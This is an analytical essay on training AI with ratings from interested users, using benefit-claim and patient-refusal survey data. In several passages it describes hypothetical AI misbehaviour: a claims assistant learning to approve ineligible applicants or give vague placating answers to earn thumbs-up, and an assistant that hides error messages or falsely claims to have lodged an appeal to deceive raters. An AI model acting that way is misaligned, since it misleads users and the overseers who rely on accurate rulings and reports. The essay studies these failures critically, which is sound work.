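# Training AI on ratings from people it must sometimes rule against

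## How an AI is trained on ratings, and when the rater has a stake in the answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers apply it to language models after the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns only to continue text. The raters may be paid contractors or users of the finished product. Relying on users is awkward when an AI system decides claims, refuses requests or judges disputes, because the correct answer will often be one that a user did not want.

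Suppose a government agency runs a claims assistant for a benefit that excludes anyone with savings above £10,000. An applicant reports £8,000 in one account and £6,000 in another. The assistant correctly replies that her savings exceed the limit and she does not qualify. She presses the thumbs-down button under the reply. The agency's developer trains the next version of the assistant on applicants' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Will that version still give the correct answer to the next applicant in her position?

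### From ratings to behaviour

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimization.

Feedback collection means gathering replies and the ratings people gave them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a Meta chatbot on users' heart reactions. Each training example held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a one or a zero for whether the user had reacted with a heart. Records like this don't include the reason for the rating. In the claims example, the record would contain the applicant's message, the denial and a thumbs-down, but no judgment of whether the denial followed the rules.

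A model produces too many answers during training for people to score them all. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate any given reply, and uses its predictions as the scores. The reward model learns which features of the text go along with high and low ratings, without being given the benefit rules. If people mostly gave a thumbs-down to replies containing the words "you do not qualify", then a low score for those words is a good prediction, and the reward model is trained only to predict ratings.

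The last step changes the assistant itself. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a set of probabilities over possible answers to each prompt. Given the applicant's £14,000, the policy might produce a curt denial most of the time, a denial with an explanation fairly often, a vague reply now and then, and an approval once in a hundred tries. The developer has the policy write several answers to the same message and scores each with the reward model. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the higher-scored answers more likely and the lower-scored ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same process for the models in ChatGPT. If approvals score higher, each adjustment makes them slightly more likely, and over many thousands of adjustments the assistant can learn to approve ineligible people without anyone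 telling it to.

A simpler way to use the same score is best-of-N, which means drawing N answers from the model and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta used a procedure of this type to train the chat characters in its social products. The developers kept the top answer if it passed a threshold, then trained the model on the answers they had kept. Optimization pressure is how far training or selection pushes the policy towards highly scored answers. Developers usually limit it with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

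### Hired raters and users

In the standard form of RLHF, hired raters compare answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe crowd-workers who see more than one response to a prompt and label the one they prefer. In the claims example, a hired rater would read the applicant's message and two draft replies, perhaps one that denies the claim and one that approves it, and mark the better one. She follows written guidelines and gets no benefit payment whichever draft she picks. She is therefore an independent rater, meaning a person or model that scores an answer and has no stake in it. Because both drafts answer the same claim, neither can look worse merely because the applicant had a hopeless case. But as Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative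 shown, and both may be wrong.

A user's thumbs-down is a different sort of record, because it rates one reply without comparing it to another reply to the same claim, and it comes from the person whose claim it was. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that model providers generally get free user feedback only in this unpaired form. They say providers want it because it lets training continue without paid labelling, because pleasing users is good for business, and because feedback from each user may help a model adapt to that user's needs.

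Han and colleagues also argue that expert annotators, who follow guidelines that researchers wrote, may miss what ordinary users care about. This concern has some force even for a claims assistant, because the applicant can tell whether she understood the reply and knew what to do next, while a contractor reading it can only guess.

Companies already train models on users' reactions. Anthropic may train its models on chats that users submit through the thumbs buttons, according to its *Is my data used for training*. OpenAI added thumbs data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. Some developers collect reactions without a button. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives users versions of its Composer model, observes how they respond, and turns those responses into reward signals, according to Jackson,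 Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

Thumbs ratings bring interested raters into training. An interested rater gains or loses by what the answer says. Other forms of rating can also involve a stake. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT showed him two replies and asked which he preferred. An applicant asked to choose this way between a denial and an approval would have just as much to gain as one giving a thumbs rating. A hired rater can also acquire a small stake if she types in her own opinion and then scores the reply to it. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers. The concern is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. With paid comparisons, a developer can assign the labelling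 to someone else, whereas a thumbs button under a ruling collects ratings from the person with the most at stake.

### What a low score can mean

An unfavourable ruling is an answer that denies, refuses or finds against the person who receives it, whether or not it is correct. In ordinary speech, people tend to merge whether an answer is correct with whether it favours them, but psychologists who study fairness also separate the two. In *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) distinguish the legitimacy of an outcome from how much it materially benefits the person.

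An applicant's rating can reflect whether the reply was right, how the assistant worded it, and whether she got the money. The outcome effect is how much winning or losing changes the rating when the correctness and manner of the ruling stay the same. Suppose one group of applicants has savings of £9,900 and qualifies, while another has £10,100 and does not. Both groups are told their result correctly, in equally clear and polite replies. If the first group gives higher ratings on average, the difference is the outcome effect.

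Two features of a ruling, its correctness and its favourability, give four combinations. In the claims example they look like this:

| | The assistant approves the claim | The assistant denies the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct ruling** | The applicant has £6,000. She probably presses thumbs-up. | The applicant has £14,000. She probably presses thumbs-down. |
| **Incorrect ruling** | The applicant has £14,000, but the assistant overlooks her second account. She probably presses thumbs-up. | The applicant has £6,000, but the assistant counts her account twice. She probably presses thumbs-down. |

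The agency wants to know whether a ruling was correct, but the ratings mostly show whether it went in the applicant's favor. A developer who sees only a thumbs-down cannot tell whether the assistant applied the savings limit properly or took a benefit away from someone entitled to it. The natural reading of a thumbs-down is that the answer was bad. *CharacterFlywheel* describes it as a sign of a "poor quality, inaccurate, or unhelpful response", and OpenAI writes that it usually means something went wrong. This is a sensible default for a chatbot that helps with recipes and essays, but in an office that properly turns away a large share of its applicants, most thumbs-down marks could come from replies with nothing wrong in them.

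Signals inferred from users' behavior can mislead too. Meta's developers also tracked whether a user wrote again within ten minutes, and took this as a sign that the content was engaging and satisfactory. By that measure, an applicant who wrote back within ten minutes to dispute a denial would count as satisfied.

Wrongful approvals are the hardest of the four to notice because the applicant has no reason to complain. The agency bears the cost, or the applicant does months later if the agency asks for its money back. The rating she gave on the day of the approval reflects neither cost.

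Real marks will be less tidy than the table. Some people accept a denial when they can see the reason for it, and someone who knows that the assistant counted her account twice may be angrier than someone who really is over the limit. Marks may therefore carry some information about correctness, but its value is limited because training can change only the assistant's reply, not how much money the applicant has. If a wrongful approval for the applicant with £14,000 scores higher than the correct denial, training makes the approval more likely. For the applicant with £6,000, the same push toward approval helps, since it moves the assistant away from a wrongful denial. Training on interested raters' marks could thus repair one kind of error while producing another. The satisfaction score, which is the survey or button rating people give a service after using it, would go up in both cases.

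### Other ways for a rating to go wrong

A rater with a stake in the answer may still be honest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with labelers who misreport their preferences to steer the finished model. An applicant might do that, but she may also have no thought of the assistant's next version and simply be disappointed, or sincerely believe that the ruling is unjust. Brockner and Wiesenfeld observe that people tend to overrate their contributions and so see outcomes that favour them as fair. Someone who has paid taxes for thirty years could easily think it unfair to be refused because of a savings limit.

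Raters can also misjudge answers through ignorance, which is a separate problem from having a stake in the outcome. A hired rater who has never read the benefit rules may not know whether money in a joint account counts towards the limit, so she will approve some bad rulings and reject some good ones. Casper and colleagues argue that on difficult tasks people can judge poorly even with full information and plenty of time. When the rater lacks knowledge, a developer can hire a specialist or give the rater the rules. This does little about an outcome effect, because an applicant who knows the exact limit may still press thumbs-down on a ruling against them.

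An AI can deceive a rater by hiding information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an assistant that installs software and hides the error messages when the installation fails. The rater sees no errors, concludes that the installation worked, and rewards the assistant. A claims assistant could similarly earn a thumbs-up by saying it had lodged an appeal when it hadn't. Letting the rater see more would address this kind of deception. In the running example, though, the applicant has already seen everything that matters: her two balances, the limit, and a reply that compares them correctly.

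A rater with unusual tastes, such as one who marks down any reply longer than two sentences, does little harm in a large pool, because someone else likes long replies. Tastes do not always cancel out, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that pooled preferences may reflect the values of the more active or dominant groups. But there is no reason to expect an outcome effect to cancel out. Nearly everyone who applies for a benefit would rather receive it, so their ratings are biased in the same direction, and collecting more ratings measures that bias more precisely without reducing it.

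These problems often occur together, and an applicant can be badly informed and also have a stake in the answer. We can isolate the effect of the stake by imagining a rater who fully knows the rules, sees everything the assistant did, and has ordinary tastes. Any remaining gap between her ratings of a correct approval and an equally well-worded correct denial comes from her stake.

### Three ways to raise the score

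Consider what the assistant could write to the applicant with £14,000 that would earn a better mark than its plain denial did.

It could wrongly tell her that she qualifies. This is the crudest option and the easiest to catch, if somebody checks rulings against the rules. The assistant could also rule wrongly in less blatant ways, such as accepting a doubtful claim that the second account belongs to her sister or treating a firm limit as discretionary.

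The AI could avoid ruling by telling the applicant that eligibility depends on many circumstances, that every case is different, and that she may wish to contact the office. Each of those statements could be true, so an audit that looks only for false statements would miss this kind of reply. The applicant would have no denial to be angry about, but without an answer she might wait weeks for a payment that was never coming. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, calls deliberately vague answers that placate people "epistemic cowardice" and counts them as breaches of honesty.

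Or the assistant could rule correctly in a better manner. It would still deny the claim, but it would state the limit, show which accounts it had added together, explain how to challenge the figure, and tell her that she may apply again if her savings fall below £10,000. Anthropic describes this aim as being "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Brockner and Wiesenfeld identify two things central to how people judge their treatment by a decision-maker: a clear and adequate explanation of the reasons, and dignity and respect from whoever carries out the decision. An assistant can provide both without changing the ruling.

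The agency should want only this last change, but the reward model doesn't score it separately. It gives each reply a single number, which can rise because of a kinder explanation or a false approval. A kinder manner can also gradually become evasive, as when the sympathetic opening grows and the denial shrinks to a subordinate clause near the end. A usable test is whether the applicant knows after one reading that the answer is no and why.

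Early in training, the assistant may have plenty of room to improve its manner, especially if it started out curt. But once the wording of a denial is about as good as it can be, the assistant can raise its score on that claim only by making the ruling less clear or reversing it.

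## Benefit claimants who were turned down

Public benefit offices survey the people they turn down, so there are figures for how much a refusal lowers ratings. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers pensions, disability benefits and unemployment benefits. *DWP claimant service and experience survey 2012* (Howat, Norden and Romanou, 2013) describes 7,022 interviews, nearly all by telephone, with people who had dealt with the department in the previous six months. The main question was how satisfied they were with the service overall.

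Of the people who got Disability Living Allowance, 86% were satisfied, as were 91% of those who got Attendance Allowance, a disability benefit for people over pension age who need someone to look after them. Among the 380 people whose claim for one or the other had failed, 61% were satisfied, which is 25 to 30 percentage points lower. Most refused claimants were therefore still satisfied, which suggests that not everyone who is told "no" would give a thumbs-down.

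### What else separates winners from losers

The gap in the British survey does not reflect the outcome alone, because the correctness of the decisions and the way DWP handled them also varied. The survey did not measure whether a decision was right, so the 380 include some people whom DWP had wrongly turned down and who had good reason to complain. DWP may also have taken longer over the claims it refused, or explained those decisions worse.

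The claimants differ too. Among successful claimants, 55% of those on Attendance Allowance were very satisfied, against 35% of those on Disability Living Allowance, but the survey puts unsuccessful claimants for both benefits in one group. Howat and colleagues also found that Disability Living Allowance claimants with a limiting disability were less satisfied than those without one. People with severe conditions presumably succeed more often, so the successful group may contain more people who would have given a low rating anyway, which may hide part of the effect.

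The researchers drew their sample from people who were in contact with DWP, or receiving benefits, in the last three months of 2011, and interviewed them between May and July 2012. Many refused claimants had therefore probably had months to calm down or get angrier, whereas chatbot users give a thumbs-down within seconds of a reply.

DWP could isolate the effect of the outcome much better with Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which has been replacing Disability Living Allowance for adults. To qualify, a claimant needs at least eight points for either daily living or mobility (DWP, *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations*, 2026). Claimants with seven points and claimants with eight have much the same difficulties and go through the same assessment, but only those with eight get the money. The difference between their ratings would be mostly due to the result, provided that officials do not raise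 borderline scores to eight.

### The refused claimants who were very satisfied

Among refused claimants, 18% (roughly 70 people) said they were very satisfied. Howat and colleagues found that 76% of this group thought DWP had decided in a reasonable time, compared with 39% of the other refused claimants, and 45% called the explanation very clear, compared with 18%.

This fits a large body of research on procedural justice, or how fair people think the process behind a decision was. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind found that people accept losing more readily when the process seems fair to them, for instance because they had a chance to put their side. Brockner and Wiesenfeld, who stressed explanation and respect, reviewed 45 samples and found that the fairness of the process made the most difference to people who had done badly, while the result made the most difference to people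 who thought the process unfair.

This is fairly good news for the claims assistant. A careful explanation should add little to the rating of an approval, because the applicant is already pleased, but more to the rating of a denial. Training on ratings would then reward the assistant for explaining denials well, at least until its explanations could not be improved further.

Ratings of the process may depend on the result. A ten-week wait may seem reasonable to someone who gets the money and disgraceful to someone who doesn't. This makes it hard to correct afterwards for how a claim was handled. Suppose an analyst tries to isolate the effect of the money by comparing successful and rejected applicants who gave the explanation the same mark. If rejection made people mark the explanation down, the rejected applicants probably received better letters than the successful ones they are compared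 with. The comparison would then understate the effect of the outcome. Asking applicants to rate "only the explanation" has the same problem.

The comparison among refused claimants is safer in one respect. They all lost, so the outcome of their claims cannot explain why some were happier than others about the timing. How much they had hoped for might explain it, as might a general goodwill towards DWP. The differences were widest on the vaguer questions. Of the very satisfied, 69% felt very comfortable dealing with DWP, against 10% of the other refused claimants. They were also far more confident that DWP would avoid mistakes (51% against 9%) and would tell them about other benefits they could claim (49% against 6%). A clear letter about one failed claim gives little reason to expect unprompted advice about other benefits, so at least some of these people seem to have thought well of the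 department in general and answered every question accordingly.

Better evidence would come from facts that don't depend on the claimant's mood, such as how many days DWP took or how an independent rater scored the letter. If refused claimants who had short waits and clear letters gave higher ratings than other refused claimants, that would be a reason to think the service affected their ratings. The 2012 comparison makes it plausible that people take a refusal better when they are treated well, but it doesn't show how much better.

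### American applicants before and after the decision

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) also runs disability benefits, and for years it surveyed applicants at different stages of their claims. It sent one questionnaire to people waiting for a decision and another to people it had just approved or refused. It reported the answers of approved and refused applicants separately. It usually wrote to 10,000 people in each group. In its notes on the resulting dataset, which covers fiscal years 2008 to 2018, SSA counts people as satisfied if they rated its service good, very good or excellent on a six-point scale.

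| Fiscal year | Satisfied while waiting | Satisfied after approval | Satisfied after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 84% | 92% | 53% |
| 2010 | 83% | 92% | 51% |
| 2014 | 81% | 91% | 51% |

The figures come from paperwork that SSA filed before later rounds of the survey. The oldest are in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2010 Disability Initial Claims Report Card (DICRC) Survey* and the newest are in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2016 Disability Initial Claims Report Card (DICRC) Survey*. SSA reported the 2010 figures in a filing between those two. The gap between approved and refused applicants stayed at about 40 points throughout.

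These surveys are more informative than the British one because they also cover people still waiting for a decision, who include both future winners and future losers. If losers were simply harder to please, they would already have been less satisfied while they waited. In 2014, 81% of waiting applicants were satisfied, and SSA estimates that it approves 32% of claims. Even if every future winner was satisfied, about 72% of future losers must have been satisfied too for the total to reach 81%. After the decision only 51% of losers were, so satisfaction among refused applicants fell by at least 21 points, and by 30 if winners and losers had started out level.

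This assumes that the people who replied were typical of those who did not. It also does not remove the effect of bad letters and wrong decisions. But approved applicants had a similar wait and were more satisfied than people still waiting, so the process alone is unlikely to have caused the fall in satisfaction.

A refused applicant can appeal to an administrative law judge, and SSA also surveyed people after those hearings. SSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2017 Hearing Process Report Card (HPRC) Survey* gives satisfaction rates, apparently from fiscal 2013, of 85% for people who won and 40% for people who lost. Claimants can put their case to the judge face to face or by video, which is much of what procedural-justice researchers recommend. Yet people who lost at a hearing were less satisfied than people who lost at the first stage. This suggests that a chance to speak doesn't reliably make up for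 another refusal, though the comparison isn't a fair test of hearings, because these claimants had already lost at least once and had gone through a much longer process.

Reporting satisfaction separately for approved and refused applicants is an easy way to correct for differences in approval rates. In the 2016 filing, SSA expected to approve about 28% of claims in its Atlanta region and 38% in its New York region. Suppose both regions treated people equally well, so that 91% of approved and 51% of refused applicants were satisfied in each. The combined score would still be about 62% for Atlanta and 66% for New York. A manager judged on that score could close the gap by approving more claims. With separate scores, approving more people would not in itself raise either number.

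A developer could do the same with an AI system by comparing each denial only with other denials. This would stop the reward model from scoring approvals higher just because they are approvals, but the developer would need another way to determine whether a claim should be denied.

### Who gets asked, and who answers

A satisfaction score can also look good because many refused applicants don't reply to the survey. In fiscal 2014, 58% of the approved applicants whom SSA contacted returned the form, compared with 26% of the refused ones. When SSA added two reminder postcards to its mailings in fiscal 2009, the response rate rose by 4 percentage points among waiting applicants and 7 among approved ones, but there was no comparable rise among refused applicants. SSA attributed their weaker response to "the impact of the unfavorable decision".

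A pooled score would have hidden the loss. If every approved and refused applicant had replied, and those who stayed silent felt the same as those in their group who replied, about 64% would have been satisfied. Among the forms returned, the figure would have been about 72%. Thumbs buttons are also voluntary, so a claims assistant's average rating may be similarly inflated. The assistant could still learn to avoid denials, because the refused applicants who do press the button train the reward model to score denials badly.

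Other surveys leave out the people who were unsuccessful. The Social Security Administration reported that 90.7% of people filing online for retirement benefits were satisfied, but it surveyed only those who had managed to save or submit an application. The agency acknowledged that this limits what it can learn about failed attempts.

DWP's current survey seems to leave out most refused claimants. For 2024–25, DWP (2025) reports that 87% of benefit customers were satisfied, based on 9,029 interviews. The sample includes people who made a new claim, but in a footnote about Disability Living Allowance for children, DWP notes that even an extended sample "still only included customers whose claims actually started". The word "still" suggests that the same restriction applies to other benefits, although DWP states it only for this one.

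The answers about payments also suggest that refused claimants were underrepresented in the survey. Interviewers asked people whether DWP had paid them when it said it would, and DWP left out anyone to whom the question did not apply. Of 1,041 PIP customers interviewed, 1,029 remained, and 96% of those said yes. The 1,041 included 456 people with new claims. Over the five years to April 2026, DWP awarded PIP on only 43% of ordinary new claims, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). If refused claimants had appeared in the survey in proportion, about 260 of the 456 would have had no payment to judge. But only about 50 of all 1,041 customers were left out or did not say yes.

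So the 87% mostly describes people who receive a benefit, and it can't be compared with the 2012 figures, which included people whose disability benefit applications had failed. Such a score also creates a different incentive from a thumbs button. An office doesn't improve its score by approving an ineligible person to avoid a complaint, because a refusal removes that person from the survey. For the same reason, refusing people rudely or wrongly doesn't lower the score. An AI system trained on such ratings would get no feedback on how it delivers denials.

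An older complaint concerns the firms that carry out medical assessments for DWP. Benefits and Work, a membership website for claimants, asked DWP under freedom-of-information law how it arrived at satisfaction rates above 90%. The answers showed that the firms surveyed claimants themselves, mainly by telephone and without anonymity, and had targets to meet. In 2017–18 they collected 11,012 responses about PIP, from around 1% of claimants, and asked only one question, about the overall experience. The site also says that most claimants gave their rating before they knew the decision, but its evidence for this is anecdotal because DWP did not answer the question about timing. The confirmed facts are worrying even without that claim, because a claimant who is waiting for money, or who may need another assessment later, has a reason to be polite to a caller from the firm that assesses her.

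### When the refused claimant is right

An agency should still pay attention to the people it turns down. A PIP claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask DWP to look at it again (mandatory reconsideration), and may then appeal to an independent tribunal. Over the five years to April 2026, 28% of completed reconsiderations changed the award, according to DWP. Of the appeals against initial decisions made between 2021 and 2025, DWP conceded 19% before a tribunal heard them. Tribunals decided about 20,000 benefit appeals at a hearing between April and June 2026, 60% of them in the claimant's favour (*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, 2026). For PIP the share was 67%.

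A tribunal can rate a benefit decision independently, which neither the claimant nor DWP can do. Tribunals side with the claimant two times out of three, so it is hard to dismiss refused claimants' anger as mere resentment at losing.

The 67% figure is also not the share of refusals that are wrong. Tribunal hearings overturned only 3% of all initial PIP decisions made after an assessment, including those that granted an award. Most people never reach a hearing. About a third of those who completed a reconsideration of an initial decision went on to appeal, presumably those with the strongest cases or the most persistence. Some reversals may also rest on evidence that the first official never saw. But the 3% figure understates the error rate, because it treats every decision that nobody took to a hearing as correct.

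People have different reasons for not challenging a decision. DWP interviewed 37 PIP claimants in depth, of whom 20 had not asked for a reconsideration, and 13 of those 20 had received no award. Some who let the decision stand were satisfied with it, while others were worn out or believed that nothing would change. One man who did not challenge his decision could not make sense of the letter, which seemed to accept his blood-pressure problem but held his few medications against him. A challenge does not always signal an error either, since some claimants used the reconsideration mainly to complain. Those who did challenge most often disagreed with their points, especially if they had scored none, or felt that the assessment did not match their daily lives. An independent rater could check these complaints about accuracy.

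The numbers are easier to follow from start to finish in the United States, because SSA's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* tracks workers by the year in which they applied. Of those who applied in 2019, 21.2% won benefits at the first decision, 2.8% at reconsideration and 7.6% at a hearing or above. So about a third of the people who eventually got the benefit had been turned down at first, and roughly 13% of those who failed at first later won.

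The same table shows that SSA turned down 39% of the 2019 applicants on technical grounds, which involve no judgment about health, most commonly because they had not worked enough in recent years. This work requirement is similar to the savings limit in the claims example, and an applicant who doesn't meet it may resent the decision as bitterly as someone whose illness SSA misjudged.

A low rating on a denial is therefore a reasonable reason to review the decision, but it is a poor substitute for the review. An agency could send disputed denials to a reviewer and train its assistant on the findings, whichever side they favored. Upheld denials would have to count as successes, or the assistant would learn only from cases in which it should have said yes. If the findings came from tribunals, the labels would arrive slowly, because the average benefit case there took 37 weeks to close. Reviewing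 only disputed denials would also miss wrongful approvals, so the agency would have to select some approvals for review itself, including those that received a thumbs-up.

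## Patients whose requests were refused

Doctors, too, should often refuse what patients ask for, such as an antibiotic for a cold or a scan for back pain that will get better by itself. In the United States, patients then rate the doctor, and some employers base part of the doctor's pay on those ratings. The benefit surveys could not address whether decision-makers grant more requests when the people they might refuse also rate them, but medicine offers evidence on this.

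### The cost of a single refusal

*Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction* (Jerant, Fenton and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,319 visits by 1,141 adults to 56 family physicians. Patients reported what they had asked for and whether the doctor had agreed, and answered standard satisfaction questions about the doctor. The physicians granted about 85% of requests. The researchers converted the satisfaction scores to percentiles, then compared patients who were refused a request with patients who were granted the same kind of request.

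Patients rated doctors about 20 percentile points lower when refused a referral to a specialist. The drop was also about 20 points for a new medicine other than a painkiller or an antibiotic, 11 for a painkiller, and 9 for a laboratory test. Ratings were not clearly lower after refusals of antibiotics or imaging, but the doctors agreed to most requests, so the study probably included few refusals of either kind and could have missed a real drop.

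This comparison is better controlled than the one between successful and failed benefit claimants, because all the patients had asked for something similar and the researchers adjusted for health, personality and whether the patient had seen the doctor before. They did not judge whether each refusal was medically right. Rushed doctors might also refuse more requests and explain less, in which case some of the 20-point difference would be due to the rush rather than the refusals.

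Larger studies of telemedicine did find a ratings penalty when doctors didn't prescribe antibiotics. According to Advisory Board (2018), Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018) examined 8,437 remote appointments for respiratory infections between January 2013 and August 2016, which patients rated from zero to five stars. Viruses cause most of these infections in adults, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. The 85 doctors still prescribed an antibiotic in 66% of the visits, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

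Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis at a company that trains its clinicians to avoid unnecessary antibiotics (*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*). They included only patients with colds or bronchitis and excluded those with any other condition that might have justified an antibiotic, so by their criteria every antibiotic prescription in the sample was a mistake.

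| Share of visits with five stars | Antibiotic | Another drug | No prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and colleagues, 8,437 visits | about 90% | about 86% | about 72% |
| Kambam and colleagues, 47,695 rated visits | 97.7% | 95.6% | 92.4% |

So patients gave wrong approvals better ratings than correct denials, although many of those who left without an antibiotic may never have asked for one. The differences in the second row are small, and the researchers wonder whether they mean anything. The gap was much larger among one-star ratings. Of the 396 one-star ratings, 265 came from visits with no prescription, which made up 23% of all visits. A one-star rating was about 17 times as likely after no prescription as after an antibiotic. A developer who used the worst-rated visits as examples of bad medicine would mostly collect visits in which a clinician had properly withheld an antibiotic.

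The gap between patients who got an antibiotic and those who got no prescription was about 18 points in the earlier study and 5 in the later one. Kambam and colleagues suggest that training may have helped, since it included role-play on how to tell a patient that an antibiotic won't work. They also note that their study covered fewer conditions and a later period, when patients may have expected less. Each extra minute of a call raised the odds of five stars by about 3%, whether or not the clinician prescribed anything. If explanation softens a denial, as the benefit surveys suggest, one might expect the extra minutes to matter more to patients who got no prescription, but the length of a call is a crude measure of how well the clinician explained the decision.

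Clinicians at this company could also offer a drug other than an antibiotic, and they prescribed one in 62% of rated visits. It was most commonly a drug for symptoms, such as a cough medicine or a nasal spray. This can be good care, and a claims assistant could similarly point a refused applicant to a benefit she does qualify for. But training on ratings would also reward offers that please the applicant without helping her.

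### Studies that found little or no penalty

Most of the research that contradicts Jerant and colleagues concerns opioids, painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. Sharp, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Satisfaction With Care After Reducing Opioids for Chronic Pain*, looked at 2,492 visits by long-term opioid patients at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health system. After 29% of the visits, the patient's daily dose fell below a safety threshold for at least a month. Patients rated 86.4% of these visits favourably, compared with 89.9% of the others.

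Sharp and colleagues found that, after adjustment, the odds of an unfavourable score were 31% higher when the opioid dose was reduced. The 95% confidence interval ran from no difference to 73% higher, so the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They conclude that reducing opioids is not linked to lower satisfaction, but their figures are less reassuring. Taken at face value, the raw percentages amount to one extra unfavourable score for about every 29 reductions. Sharp and colleagues reasonably argue that no doctor should keep many patients on dangerous doses to avoid one bad score. In AI training, such a danger counts against a good rating only if the developer builds it into the reward.

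A dose reduction isn't the same as a refusal either, since some of these patients may have wanted to cut down, and the researchers could not tell why the dose fell. In the study by Jerant and colleagues, by contrast, the patient had asked for something and the doctor had said no.

Schwartz, Tai and colleagues (2014) matched survey answers from 4,749 emergency department patients at two New England hospitals to their medical records and found no association between receiving opioids and satisfaction (UMass Medical School, 2015). Waiting times and communication mattered far more, according to Kavita Babu, one of the researchers. Relias Media's *ED Patient Satisfaction Scores Unaffected by Opioid Prescribing* (2016) reports that 29.6% of the patients had received an opioid. Many of the other 70% must have had no need for one. If only a few of them had asked and been refused, their annoyance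 would hardly show in the group's average.

Studies that compare whole practices or hospitals dilute the effect of a refusal even further. North and colleagues (2018) found that patients whose primary care doctors prescribed more opioids were no happier with their pain management. Lee and colleagues (2017) compared 47 Michigan hospitals by how much opioid medication surgical patients collected in the month after discharge. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores* reports that the fifth of hospitals with the lowest prescribing scored 69.5 on pain management and the fifth with the highest scored 69.1. However, the HCAHPS survey asks about pain during the hospital stay, while the study measured opioids collected afterwards.

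A practice's average rating can show almost no effect from refusals even when each one lowers the patient's rating substantially. Suppose refusing a painkiller lowers a doctor's rating for that visit by 11 percentile points, and one doctor refuses painkillers in 2% of visits while a stricter colleague does so in 6%. The stricter doctor's average would be less than half a point lower, a gap that differences in waiting times or parking could easily hide. A chatbot's developer usually has a rating for each reply, so the study of single refusals is the better guide to what a reward model would learn.

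Illness can also hide a link between prescriptions and satisfaction. *Satisfaction with Health Care Among Prescription Opioid Recipients* (Jerant, Agnoli and Franks, 2020) used survey data on 69,985 American adults. Before adjustment for health, 20% of people with six or more opioid prescriptions a year were in the most satisfied quarter, compared with 26% of people with none. After adjustment, the figures were 32% for people with six or more prescriptions and 25% for people with none. People in poor health tend to be less satisfied with their care and to receive more opioids, so a study that ignores health can wrongly associate opioids with lower satisfaction. The adjusted figures don't prove that the prescriptions raised satisfaction, as these patients might have had closer relationships with their doctors.

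Patients may take a refusal better from a doctor they know. At Kaiser, a dose reduction was associated with 50% higher odds of an unfavourable score when patients saw someone other than their assigned doctor. When they saw their assigned doctor, the odds were only 16% higher, which could easily be chance. A patient who trusts her doctor may take a refusal as advice. But a direct test found no significant difference between the two groups, so the effect of familiarity remains a plausible guess. If it's right, a claims assistant that deals with each applicant once is in the same position as the unfamiliar doctor.

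Only about 18% of the Kaiser patients who received a survey answered it, so the replies could be unrepresentative. Sharp and colleagues assume that patients who were unhappy about a reduction would be more likely to reply, which would exaggerate the penalty. But refused applicants in the American disability surveys were less likely to reply, and if Kaiser's patients behaved like them, the true penalty would be larger than the study found. Telemedicine patients who got no prescription were also slightly less likely to leave a rating.

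### Whether ratings change what doctors do

Doctors may refuse a request even when they know that refusing will lower their ratings. Most of the evidence that ratings change decisions comes from doctors' own reports. *Impact of Patient Satisfaction Ratings on Physicians and Clinical Care* (Zgierska, Rabago and Miller, 2014) describes an anonymous online survey of a state medical society. Of the 155 physicians who replied, 59% said that their pay depended partly on satisfaction ratings. Almost half thought that pressure for better scores promoted inappropriate care, including unnecessary antibiotics and opioids.

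The 155 respondents were about 4% of the society's members, and doctors who resent being rated had the most reason to fill in the form. More than half worked in emergency medicine. They reported their beliefs about the effects of pressure, and the survey did not include a check of anyone's prescriptions. The survey is decent evidence that some doctors feel the pressure, but little evidence of how many unnecessary prescriptions result.

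In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, several clinicians likewise blamed payment rules for inappropriate opioid use. One hospital doctor believed that a hospital does not get paid unless its patients' pain is well controlled. In fact, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, held back only 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributed the money according to various quality measures. One measure was a patient survey, and three of its 32 questions were about pain.

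The pressure from patient ratings may have grown as it passed from hospitals to individual doctors. KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers* reports that hospitals commonly base at least part of physicians' pay on patient ratings. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, had said that its survey was valid only for comparing hospitals, not individual staff, according to KevinMD (2016), a website for doctors' essays. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the telemedicine company Martinez and colleagues studied counted each visit's rating towards the doctor's overall score.

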